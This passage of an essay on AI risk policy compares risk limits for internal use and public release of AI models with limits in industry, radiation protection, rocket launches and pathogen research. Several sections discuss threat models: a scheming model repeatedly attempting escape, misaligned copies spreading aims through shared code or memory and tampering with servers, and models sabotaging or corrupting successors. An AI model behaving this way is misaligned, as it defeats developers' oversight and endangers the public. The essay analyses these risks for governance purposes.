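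| Some versions refuse nothing | Stricter | Estimate |
| Harm can carry over into successor models | Stricter | Estimate, if it includes indirect harm |
| Outsiders can check very little | Stricter | Evidence for the estimate |
| Benefits go first to the developer | Stricter | Tolerance |
| Outsiders have not consented | Stricter | Tolerance |
| Every death counts the same | Equal | Tolerance |

Most of the arguments on both sides therefore give no reason to change the risk tolerance. The rest are about who benefits from internal use and whether anyone has agreed to its risks.

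### Who benefits

Putting people at risk is easier to justify when they stand to gain something. People outside a company can use a released model, and *Beware delaying public deployment* lists further benefits of wide access: power is less concentrated, outside safety researchers have better models to study and work with, and society learns what AI can do. METR gives an example of the last benefit. Someone with access to a model that can make a photorealistic picture of anything can fool people who don't know this is possible, but people who know can be suitably distrustful of pictures.

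The developer gets the first gains from internal AI research. Stix and colleagues argue that automating this research could create a "winner takes all" contest, in which the leading company uses its models to get further ahead. Outsiders would then face the risk while the company kept much of the benefit, and some might be worse off even without a catastrophe.

People who use a released model benefit from it right away. Faster internal research may eventually bring everyone better medicine and cheaper goods, as a developer could argue, but only if the research succeeds and the company chooses to share the results. This difference supports accepting somewhat less risk from research that mainly speeds up the developer's own progress.

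The risk tolerance for internal use should depend on what the use is for, rather than being lower for all internal use. Testing a model for dangerous abilities mostly benefits the people those abilities could harm, whether or not they are customers. Work on defences against cyberattacks or disease can also benefit the people at risk. This rule is hard to apply when the same staff use the same model both for safety tests and to train its successor, so a company would have to separate those permissions or apply the lower tolerance to both.

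A developer can also count safety benefits twice. If a month of internal testing halves the risk of a later release, the developer can subtract that reduction from the risk of the testing. It should not then also raise its limit on internal risk for the same benefit.

### Who could consent

Employees can accept some danger to themselves in exchange for pay, as workers do in other industries, but they can't accept the risk of an epidemic on behalf of a city's residents.

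Public release also endangers people who never agreed to it, since customers who accept a company's terms accept them only for themselves. But people at least know about a release, so they can prepare for it, protest or ask their government to step in, which they can't do when a company uses a model internally in secret.

A government could perhaps accept a risk on the public's behalf if it knew about the risk and could refuse it. California's rules fall well short of this. Large developers must regularly send the state assessments of their internal risks, but Transformer reports that legislators dropped a requirement to publish them after companies objected. The state official who reviews the assessments can't make a company change anything.

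The argument from consent is therefore strongest when internal use is secret. If a company told the public what its models could do, how it used them and what risk it estimated, internal use would be closer to public release in this respect. The public still wouldn't have consented, but it doesn't fully consent to public release either. A company that wants the same risk limit in both settings could strengthen its case by disclosing more.

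### What a developer can take back

METR notes that a company can stop internal use or take a model off its public service, and that either step ends the risks from further use. The danger of theft continues as long as the company keeps the weights without strong security. Supporters of a looser internal limit often count quick withdrawal as an advantage of internal use, but it is a much clearer advantage over publishing the weights than over a service the company controls.

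The changes a model makes may also outlast it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how one running copy of a model could pass misaligned aims to others through shared code or memory files. That copy might also tamper with the servers that run the others. A model that passed its tests could therefore become dangerous during use, and switching off the original copy might not undo its effects. Redwood Research considers this quite unlikely with the models of spring 2026, because they were still poor at long-term planning and stealth. Its real example comes from a released model, xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Misalignment can therefore spread this way both inside a company and after public release, but an internal model with privileged access could also corrupt its successors,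 which the developer could retrain only if it discovered the corruption.

How quickly a company responds to escape attempts also matters. Shlegeris would not be shocked if a scheming model had only a 1% chance of escaping each time it tried, even from a fairly irresponsible company. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. A company that withdraws the model after the first few attempts avoids most of this risk. Shlegeris thinks staff might well recognise the scheming before the total chance became very high, but they would have to notice the failed attempts.

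Withdrawing a model also slows the developer's own work. When OpenAI took its long-running model away from staff, an employee known as Roon welcomed the decision as a good sign for safety because it came "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI accepted the slowdown, at least for a time. The more a company relies on a model, the more reason it has to keep it running while people argue about whether a warning is serious.

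Being able to withdraw a model quickly can lower the estimated risk of harms that develop slowly and visibly. It does little to reduce the risk of theft or of a hidden flaw in a successor model, and it is not a reason to accept more risk of either.

### When customers may have a model that staff may not

A stricter internal limit might end up governing public release too, because developers use their models internally before releasing them, as well as afterwards. Suppose a company accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for public release but only 1 in 50,000 for internal use, and a model poses a risk of 1 in 20,000 in either setting. Under these limits, the company could let customers use the model but not its own staff. But it would have to use the model internally to test it before release, so in practice it might never release it.

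This is a good argument against applying the stricter limit to a whole model, but a much weaker one against limiting what staff may do with it. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its privileged tasks, such as AI research or producing training data, and include models that outsiders can also use. A company could follow that definition and let its staff use a released model through the same service as customers, with the same refusals and no special access. An employee who asks it to improve an email adds hardly any risk. The company could still forbid the model to change training code. It could also test an unreleased model in isolation before giving it any privileged task, so the model could still be released.

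*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further. For models that can do nearly all AI research, its author thinks the best policy would be to release them publicly before the company uses them for its own AI research. More broadly, the post recommends not delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

Other developers could use a publicly released model for their own AI research. The author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of public release, though safeguards that block such research might reduce it. Release could also help people misuse the model. The author accepts that delaying the release of the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. He or she is unsure about the medium term and thinks delay would probably be harmful in the long term, because society would be less prepared for later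 models. The author calls the recommendation tentative.

The post also shows a danger in setting a looser internal limit, one that doesn't depend on how many employees use the model. If a company may use models internally that are too risky to release, it can keep strengthening its private models while the public falls further behind. In some cases this may help, since defenders could use the stronger models before attackers get them. But the company would have to keep the gap under control for a long time, and a sudden release later could catch everyone unprepared.

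### Misuse by strangers and misalignment with privileged access

Internal use can be safer than public release for some risks and more dangerous for others. People who call it safer are often thinking of a stranger with a biological weapon, while those who call it more dangerous are often thinking of a model that sabotages research.

Most of the risk of misuse by strangers comes from public release. A company with few, well-vetted users and working filters for its contractors should find it easier to keep the risk of misuse low internally. It can apply the same risk tolerance in both settings and still use lighter safeguards against misuse by staff. Raising the internal tolerance would only allow the company to run a risk internally that it would not accept from its customers.

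The number of human users is a much less useful measure of risk when the concern is misalignment. Vetting an engineer does not show that the model is safe, and one engineer can start many copies of it. The risk depends more on whether those copies can change code, reach the weights or influence the training of a successor. Internal use may need much stronger safeguards against misalignment than a public service does, even if the company accepts the same level of risk for both.

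Separating the harms removes the need to argue about whether internal use or public release is more dangerous in general, but it doesn't settle how likely misalignment is. Two people could agree on a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether a particular model meets it, because one thinks the model is probably trustworthy and the other doesn't.

It also leaves a disagreement about values. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should use the same tolerance for both harms and both settings. Someone who also cares about fairness has a reason to tolerate less risk from secret research that mainly benefits the developer. The second view seems more persuasive, because the people at risk don't share in the early benefits and have no chance to object. These arguments don't show whether the tolerance should be half the public figure or a hundredth of it, but they support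 using the public figure as a ceiling for internal use and going below it for undisclosed work that speeds up AI research.

Misuse by a company's own leaders does not fit either category. Shlegeris distinguishes the danger of weak people gaining destructive abilities from that of powerful people gaining even more power, such as a chief executive who uses AI to become a dictator. Refusal training and account monitoring are designed for customers, and a chief executive may have the authority to switch them off. One commenter on his post replies that refusals could still help, because the executive might need a version of the model that does not refuse, and the company could restrict access to it. That works only if someone can deny the executive access. The same leaders usually set the company's internal limit and decide whether it has been met, so a stricter limit would offer little protection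 against them unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

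## Compare with industries that separate workers from the public

Many industries let their workers face more danger than people who live nearby do, often ten times as much. This practice only partly supports a looser risk limit for AI models used inside a company, because worker limits cover harm to workers, while an AI catastrophe would mostly kill people outside the company.

### Limits for workers and for the public

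The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive a radiation dose of no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and members of the public no more than 1. A millisievert is a unit of dose weighted for the harm it does to the body. These limits apply to planned exposure, such as the dose from running a reactor normally, and do not cap the chance of an accident.

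Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), measures risk as the yearly probability of death. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. HSE would normally rule out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever its benefits. It usually asks for little further action when a risk is "broadly acceptable". Tolerable risks fall in between, and people live with them for the sake of some benefit. The operator must keep these risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

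A risk to workers becomes unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. Risks below about 1 in a million are broadly acceptable for both groups, so the thresholds differ only at the upper boundary.

These limits go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". AI developers set their own limits without a comparable public process.

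HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". It derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries stay well below them. In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying. A company that adopted only the 1 in 1,000 limit would leave out the duty to reduce risk as far below it as is reasonably practicable.

American rules for commercial rocket launches also set different limits for two groups. Under *Safety criteria* (14 CFR 450.101, eCFR), a company may launch only if the chance of a casualty to any one member of the public is at most 1 in a million. The limit is looser for "neighboring operations personnel", at 1 in 100,000. A 2019 proposal in the Federal Register, *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements*, defined these personnel as members of the public who are on a launch site or an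 adjacent one. The criteria set no numerical limit for the launch company's own crew.

| Limit | Workers or nearby personnel | Other members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose per year | 20 millisieverts, averaged over five years | 1 millisievert |
| UK: one person's risk of death per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| US launches: one person's risk of becoming a casualty, per launch | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
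| US launches: expected casualties in the whole group, per launch | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The launch limits count casualties instead of deaths, and they apply to each launch instead of each year. A company that launched 100 times a year could expose someone living nearby to a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 while meeting the limit every time. Risk would add up in the same way if an AI developer set a limit for each model or each experiment.

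### Whose death the worker limit covers

There are good reasons to let workers face more risk. They are paid for it, and HSE includes employment among the benefits for which people generally tolerate risk. They can usually learn about the danger before taking the job, although those with few other prospects may not have much choice. Employers can train them, give them protective equipment, measure their exposure and move them to other work if it gets too high. *Understanding risk tolerance criteria*, a 2012 paper by the consultancy Primatech, adds that it is appropriate to set public limits with some caution because the public's risk is involuntary.

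All of these reasons concern possible harm to the worker. A reactor technician's salary does not compensate a family living downwind, and the technician's dose badge does not protect the family.

If a chemical plant explodes and kills an operator inside the fence and a resident outside it, the operator's risk falls under the worker limit and the resident's under the public limit. This is true whether or not the plant has ever sold anything. According to HSE guidance on risk assessment, an accident such as an explosion on site may affect the local community as well as the employer's staff.

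Some safety measures shift risk between workers and the public. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that replaces bulk storage of a hazardous substance with drums. People outside are safer because less of the substance is in one place, but the workers who change the drums face more danger. The operator has to weigh the added risk to workers against the benefit to everyone else, which it can do only because it has kept track of the risk to each group.

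An AI developer could reasonably use a risk limit meant for workers for some internal risks, such as the risk that a robot controlled by a model injures a technician in the company's laboratory. But if the same model could help somebody start a pandemic, nearly everyone at risk is outside the company. A developer that accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk of a pandemic because the model was used internally would be applying the workers' limit to the public.

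HSE is stricter still when it can prevent exposure before it begins. Near hazardous chemical plants, it advises against most significant housing developments where the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its public limit. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing plant safer. Similarly, a developer loses relatively little by withholding access to a new AI model before staff have come to depend on it.

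### From one person's risk to the chance of an event

HSE's limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are for a single person, while a limit on catastrophe has to be for an event. To convert one into the other, let *p* be the yearly probability of the event and *f* the fraction of people it would kill. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, each person's yearly risk is *p* × *f*, so an individual limit *L* requires

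*p* × *f* ≤ *L*.

If *L* is 1 in 10,000, *p* can be as high as 1 in 1,000 for an event that would kill 10% of people, and 1 in 100 for one that would kill 1%. An event that kills one person in 10,000 could happen every year without exceeding the limit, which would mean 800,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people.

Nobody would call that tolerable, and HSE does not suggest it is. An individual limit guarantees each person a minimum level of protection. It works well for a factory, where few people are close enough to be at much risk, but it does not restrict the total number of deaths when everyone on Earth is exposed. Even HSE's "broadly acceptable" figure of 1 in a million would allow 8,000 deaths a year.

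If an activity could cause several events, the developer should add up *p* × *f* for all of them. The developer should also do this separately for the group most at risk when some people are more vulnerable. For example, a pandemic that would kill 1% of the population but 10% of people over 70 would reach the limit for the older group at a tenth of the probability needed to reach it for the population as a whole.

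Some regulators limit the probability of an event directly. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A passenger's risk depends on how often they fly, but the manufacturer can work with the figure for the aircraft.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people

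HSE has a separate criterion for accidents with many deaths. It proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a group of industrial installations stood close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

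The simplest way to extend this limit to larger accidents is to make the tolerable frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Multiplying 50 deaths by 1 in 5,000 gives 1 in 100, so the highest tolerable yearly frequency of an accident that kills *N* or more people is 1 in 100*N*. For 1,000 or more deaths, this is 1 in 100,000.

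HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for staff who assess major chemical sites, made the same assumption. It treated the 50-death criterion as one point on an F–N curve with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. An F–N curve shows how often accidents kill *N* or more people.

With a slope of −1, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as no worse than 20 accidents that kill 50 each. Someone who thinks one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, because it can overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government, would choose a steeper slope. With a slope of −2, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 2 million instead of 1 in 100,000. The HSE guidance advised caution about such extra weighting because research had cast doubt on it. That caution concerned accidents at chemical sites, though, and extra weight seems more justified for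 a catastrophe from which a society could not recover.

Extending the criterion also assumes that a rule for one industrial site can apply to an AI developer. HSE warns that the rule applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Under the staff guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risk on these grounds alone. Because the rule applies to each site, ten companies that each met it could together create ten times the risk of one.

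The table compares the individual limit with the extended criterion for events that could kill anyone in a world of 8 billion.

| Deaths | Highest yearly probability under an individual limit of 1 in 10,000 | Highest yearly probability under the extended HSE criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No effective limit | 1 in 100,000 |
| 800,000 | Certain every year | 1 in 80 million |
| 80 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8 billion |
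| 800 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 80 billion |

For 800 million deaths, the two methods differ by a factor of 80 million, so a developer can't settle how much risk to accept by promising to follow "the standards of other industries". The figure for 1,000 deaths extends HSE's criterion fairly modestly, to an accident 20 times as large as the one HSE considered. The figure for 800 million extends it by a factor of 16 million, and no developer could produce evidence that a risk was as low as 1 in 80 billion. Even for accidents far smaller than that, no one could honestly claim to meet the criterion.

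Besides limiting risk, the American launch rules require an operator to protect people in uncontrolled areas against high-consequence events. The operator can do this by being ready to abort the flight, by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. Under the last option, the operator gets no credit for the failure being unlikely. An AI developer could make a similar calculation by assuming that its model is misaligned and estimating how much harm the model could do with the permissions it has. The developer would then not have to estimate how likely misalignment is, which is the hardest part.

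### Research on dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that make viruses more transmissible are the closest parallel to internal use of a powerful AI model. Their staff are trained and few in number, they work in sealed rooms, and they may never sell a product. But the main danger is that a virus could escape, probably by infecting a worker first, and then spread and kill people on every continent.

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) and showed how someone might calculate the risk.

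American records of accidents in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, show 4 staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. In simple models, one infection with a transmissible influenza virus has a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year.

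To estimate the deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the resulting death toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The expected toll is then between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

They described these figures as illustrative and listed reasons they might be wrong. The figures could be too high, because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the accident rate at level 3 look lower than it was.

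Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who ran some of the most controversial experiments, replied that historical averages ignored the safeguards in his laboratory. *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus. He therefore started with an infection rate below 1 in 70,000 per person-year and reduced it for each safeguard. He then did the same for the chance that an infection would spread.

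| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Reduction | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of infection per person-year** | | below 14 in 1 million |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 times | below 1.4 in 1 million |
| Vaccination | about 3 times | below 5 in 10 million |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times | below 1 in 10 million |
| **Chance that an infection spreads** | | 5% to 60% |
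| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 times | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine | 100 times | 5 to 60 in 1 million |
| Virus spreads less well between people | 2 times | 2.5 to 30 in 1 million |

Fouchier multiplied the two final results, allowed for the ten people with access to the laboratory, and concluded that an infection would spread beyond its first victim less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is more than 3 million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

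Much of the gap comes from three round numbers, the factors of 10, 100 and 100, which alone lower the estimate 100,000 times. Fouchier gave reasons for them, such as that quarantine would cut a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none. But he acknowledged that he did not know the size of the first factor and had assumed it was at least 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), called that factor of 10 "arbitrary". They thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100.

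They also accused Fouchier of counting some safeguards twice. Many of the workers behind the 0.2% accident rate already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the rate partly reflects that protection. The absence of recorded viral infections also doesn't show that the rate is close to zero. If no event is recorded in *n* laboratory-years, the yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15%, not far below the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

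Their most damaging objection concerns human error. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. This put people at risk in other laboratories, where nobody had prepared for that exposure. Fouchier's calculation multiplies the effects of his safeguards, which is valid only if they fail independently, but a single mislabelled tube could bypass the cabinets, the vaccinations and the quarantine at once.

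AI developers can make the same mistake. If a company multiplies the chance that isolation fails by the chance that monitoring fails, it assumes the two failures are independent. In the evaluations Anthropic reported in July 2026, the models had internet access that the company believed they lacked. Such a false belief can weaken several safeguards, because staff may watch a system less closely when they think it is sealed.

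Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory should be safer than an average one, and his critics agreed that a risk assessment should take some account of this. But his final figure isn't credible. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports a later and more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Because that estimate covers the whole country, it suggests a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but one still far higher than Fouchier's. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, which would roughly double the total.

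Fouchier also argued that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature. But the risks from separate laboratories add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would create a combined yearly risk of 0.14% to 1.4%. The upper figure would be a large addition to the yearly risk from nature, which is about 3.3%.

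Whether this research is tolerable under HSE's public limit depends on which of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates is used. At the bottom of their range, a pandemic has a yearly probability of 0.01% and kills 0.24% of the world's population, so one laboratory adds about 1 in 4 million to each person's yearly risk of death. HSE would call that broadly acceptable. At the top of the range, the figures are 0.1% and 23%, and each person's added risk is about 1 in 4,400, which HSE would call unacceptable. The extended criterion would allow a pandemic that kills 20 million people no more than once in 2 billion years. The research fails that test by a factor of at least 200,000 across Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but passes easily on Fouchier's figures.

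These estimates differ so much that it matters who makes them. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake in the outcome to direct the assessment. Fouchier disclosed that his research depended on funding in this field and that he was an inventor on a related patent. His critics were already campaigning for the pause. Like Fouchier, an AI developer that estimates the risk of its own internal use knows its safeguards well and has a strong interest in finding that they work.

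### Early clinical trials

Medicine shows when it is reasonable to go ahead with little evidence. Before a new drug's first trial in people, its developer has only laboratory and animal results, which can be a poor guide to what will happen in humans. Regulators can still allow the trial because it usually starts with a few volunteers and a low dose. Doctors watch the volunteers closely, raise the dose in steps as they gather more evidence, and stop if something goes wrong.

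This works because an ordinary drug can harm only the people who take it, and they have agreed to the risk. A trial of a live virus that could spread from the volunteers to their families would endanger people who had not agreed, even if there were very few volunteers. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies the Nuremberg Code to experiments that endanger outsiders. Under the code, researchers may put human life at risk only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough to offset the risk and there is no safer way to achieve them.

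A short trial does not excuse a developer from basic precautions. HSE expects a factory to fit a guard to a dangerous machine even if the machine will run only briefly. The equivalent for an AI model might be isolation and monitoring from the first day, even if only three people are using it.

A developer could run an early internal trial much as doctors test a drug, starting with a few staff and few permissions and adding more of both as results come in. Suppose ten researchers use a new model in an isolated environment to summarise published papers. The exposure is small, and people can read what the model writes. If the same researchers let the model edit its successor's training code, any harm could outlast the trial, so the developer would need much stronger evidence of safety before starting.

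## Write the tolerance as a number

A developer can't copy its limit from another industry, so it has to write its own. The limit has to specify how much harm, over what period and from which models. "We accept a risk of 1 in 10,000" specifies none of these. It could refer to 50 deaths or 50 million, to a day or a decade, and to one model or every model the company runs.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy at 3% for defining a risk tolerance. The developer said it would not tolerate "severe harm" but didn't define the term, promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level, and set no criteria for misalignment. The reviewers accepted that the science of AI risk assessment is young, but they wanted the company to state the tolerance it currently uses, since it will operate with one anyway.

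### The case for and against a number

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set a limit on risk itself. Such a limit directly concerns the harm people care about, while a limit on capability may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. A risk limit also lets a company compare dangers in the same unit. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology without estimating risk may unknowingly accept far more deaths from one than from the other. A risk limit also commits the company to act on its estimates and leaves it free to adopt better safeguards as they emerge.

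The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. A general-purpose technology also has too many effects for its developer to foresee or prevent them all.

A limit may also tempt a company to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge separate steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the pathogen, and others how much it helps with producing and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to steer the total below the limit.

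People disagree about what level of risk is acceptable because they value human lives and future generations differently. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model. This argument is even stronger for internal use, where outsiders may not know that the company has made a decision.

They advise that the number should inform decisions but not determine them. If it were used directly, a company whose estimated risk exceeded it might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. But they would use the number mainly to set capability thresholds. The company writes down its tolerance, traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance without further safeguards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly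 describe risk modelling as building causal scenarios and estimating the likelihood and severity of each.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) links the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards, so that fixing any two determines the third. In its fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must provide a certain grade of security. This is meant to keep the risk of economic damage, with $500 million as the reference amount, below 1% a year. If the company can't provide that security, it must stop development until it can.

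The same tolerance can lead to different capability thresholds for internal use and public release. A model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen matters most when the public can use it, while its ability to alter code undetected is most important when it works on its own successor. A developer that sets thresholds only for public release could let its staff use a model that is good at sabotage without any extra safeguards.

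In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still mostly rely on capability thresholds and apply them differently. Some treat a threshold as the point at which to stop, and others as the point at which to add more safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the thresholds alone how much risk each company accepts. A company could follow Koessler and colleagues' cautious advice and still publish its risk tolerance, along with a written reason whenever it exceeds that tolerance.

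### Which harm, and how severe

A death toll of 1,000 is a reasonable starting point. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

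A limit on the probability of events that kill "1,000 or more" people also covers events that kill a billion. If it is the only limit, all of the permitted probability could come from the worst events. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators more often set several limits, each pairing a probability with a severity. For example, a developer could accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, including at most a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills at least a million.

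*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends eventually expressing the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. This makes different risks easy to add up, but it counts one huge disaster as no worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, as an F–N curve with a slope of −1 does. Anyone who considers the huge disaster worse needs the separate limits.

When nobody can forecast a death toll, the same framework suggests describing the harm in words and giving only its probability as a number, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company still has to say what damage counts. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, likewise prefer to state risk as an "X% chance of Y harm" where modelling is possible, and to use scenarios where the error bars are too wide for that. They think cyberattacks suit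 numbers fairly well, because small attacks will probably come before large ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. The severity of losing control of a model is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

An estimate can also separate the levels of severity. MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over 2025–2030. If a company reported its own risk this way, readers could see whether a small total included a worrying chance of catastrophic harm.

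The company should also state which causes the limit covers. If it accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten kinds of catastrophe, it accepts about 1 in 1,000 overall. Koessler and colleagues describe how the American space industry replaced three launch limits of 30 in a million each, for debris, toxic release and blast, with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, close to their sum.

Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers usually judge risks one at a time and either don't state or don't have criteria for the total risk. They ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. It probably should if the company set the limit on that risk to protect a particular group, since reducing other risks wouldn't help that group. But a model that meets every separate limit can still be unacceptable, because the people at risk face all the risks combined.

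### Over what period

A yearly limit is easy to compare with other risks, but it understates what people face over a lifetime. The formula used for the contractors also converts risks between time periods. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 0.1% over ten years if the years are independent. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, which the formula converts to about 11% a year.

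When a limit applies to each trial, the risk adds up across trials, as it does across rocket launches with a limit for each launch. A developer that accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk for every two-week internal trial, and ran 26 in a row, would accept a risk of about 1 in 400 over the year.

Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit would suit the business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The rule already suggested for sabotage avoids this problem, because all the risk created by a year of use counts toward that year's total, whenever the deaths would occur.

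### Whose risk

If the limit applies to each model separately, a company can raise its total risk by using more models. A limit on the company's total risk prevents this and also covers harm that several of its models cause together.

The public, however, faces the risk from every developer, and Caputo and colleagues criticise discussions of risk management for concentrating on individual companies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines a tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and recommends that regulators set it through a democratic process. Until they do, it recommends that each developer publish its own limit, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

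### Absolute or marginal risk

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, observes that marginal risk, the amount a model adds, is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. A marginal limit makes sense for biological terrorism, which was possible before modern AI, because a company shouldn't have to bring the world's entire risk of terrorism below its own limit.

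The added risk should be stated in percentage points. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% increase in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks kill many more people. Similarly, "our model doubles the risk" could mean a rise from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion, or from 10% to 20%.

A company also has to choose a baseline for measuring added risk, such as the tools available in 2023, its own previous model or whatever its competitors offer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline includes modern AI. Suppose ten successive models each add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If the company measures each model only against its predecessor, all ten fall well under a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though their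 combined added risk reaches it.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but it also sees problems with a fixed baseline. The dangers people face change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that keeps to an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals. These are reasons to review the limit openly from time to time, but they don't justify a baseline that rises automatically with each release.

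GovAI reports that some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a criminal could use the competitor's model instead. Koessler and colleagues worry about companies applying this argument to releases that haven't happened yet, with every company behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

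The competitor argument has some force for public release but almost none for internal use. A terrorist who already has one helpful model gains little from a second. But if two companies each use a model that might escape, there are two chances of an escape, and one company's carelessness doesn't make the other's model safer. The laboratory example in *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar point, that a laboratory with poor security doesn't become harmless because other laboratories are also dangerous.

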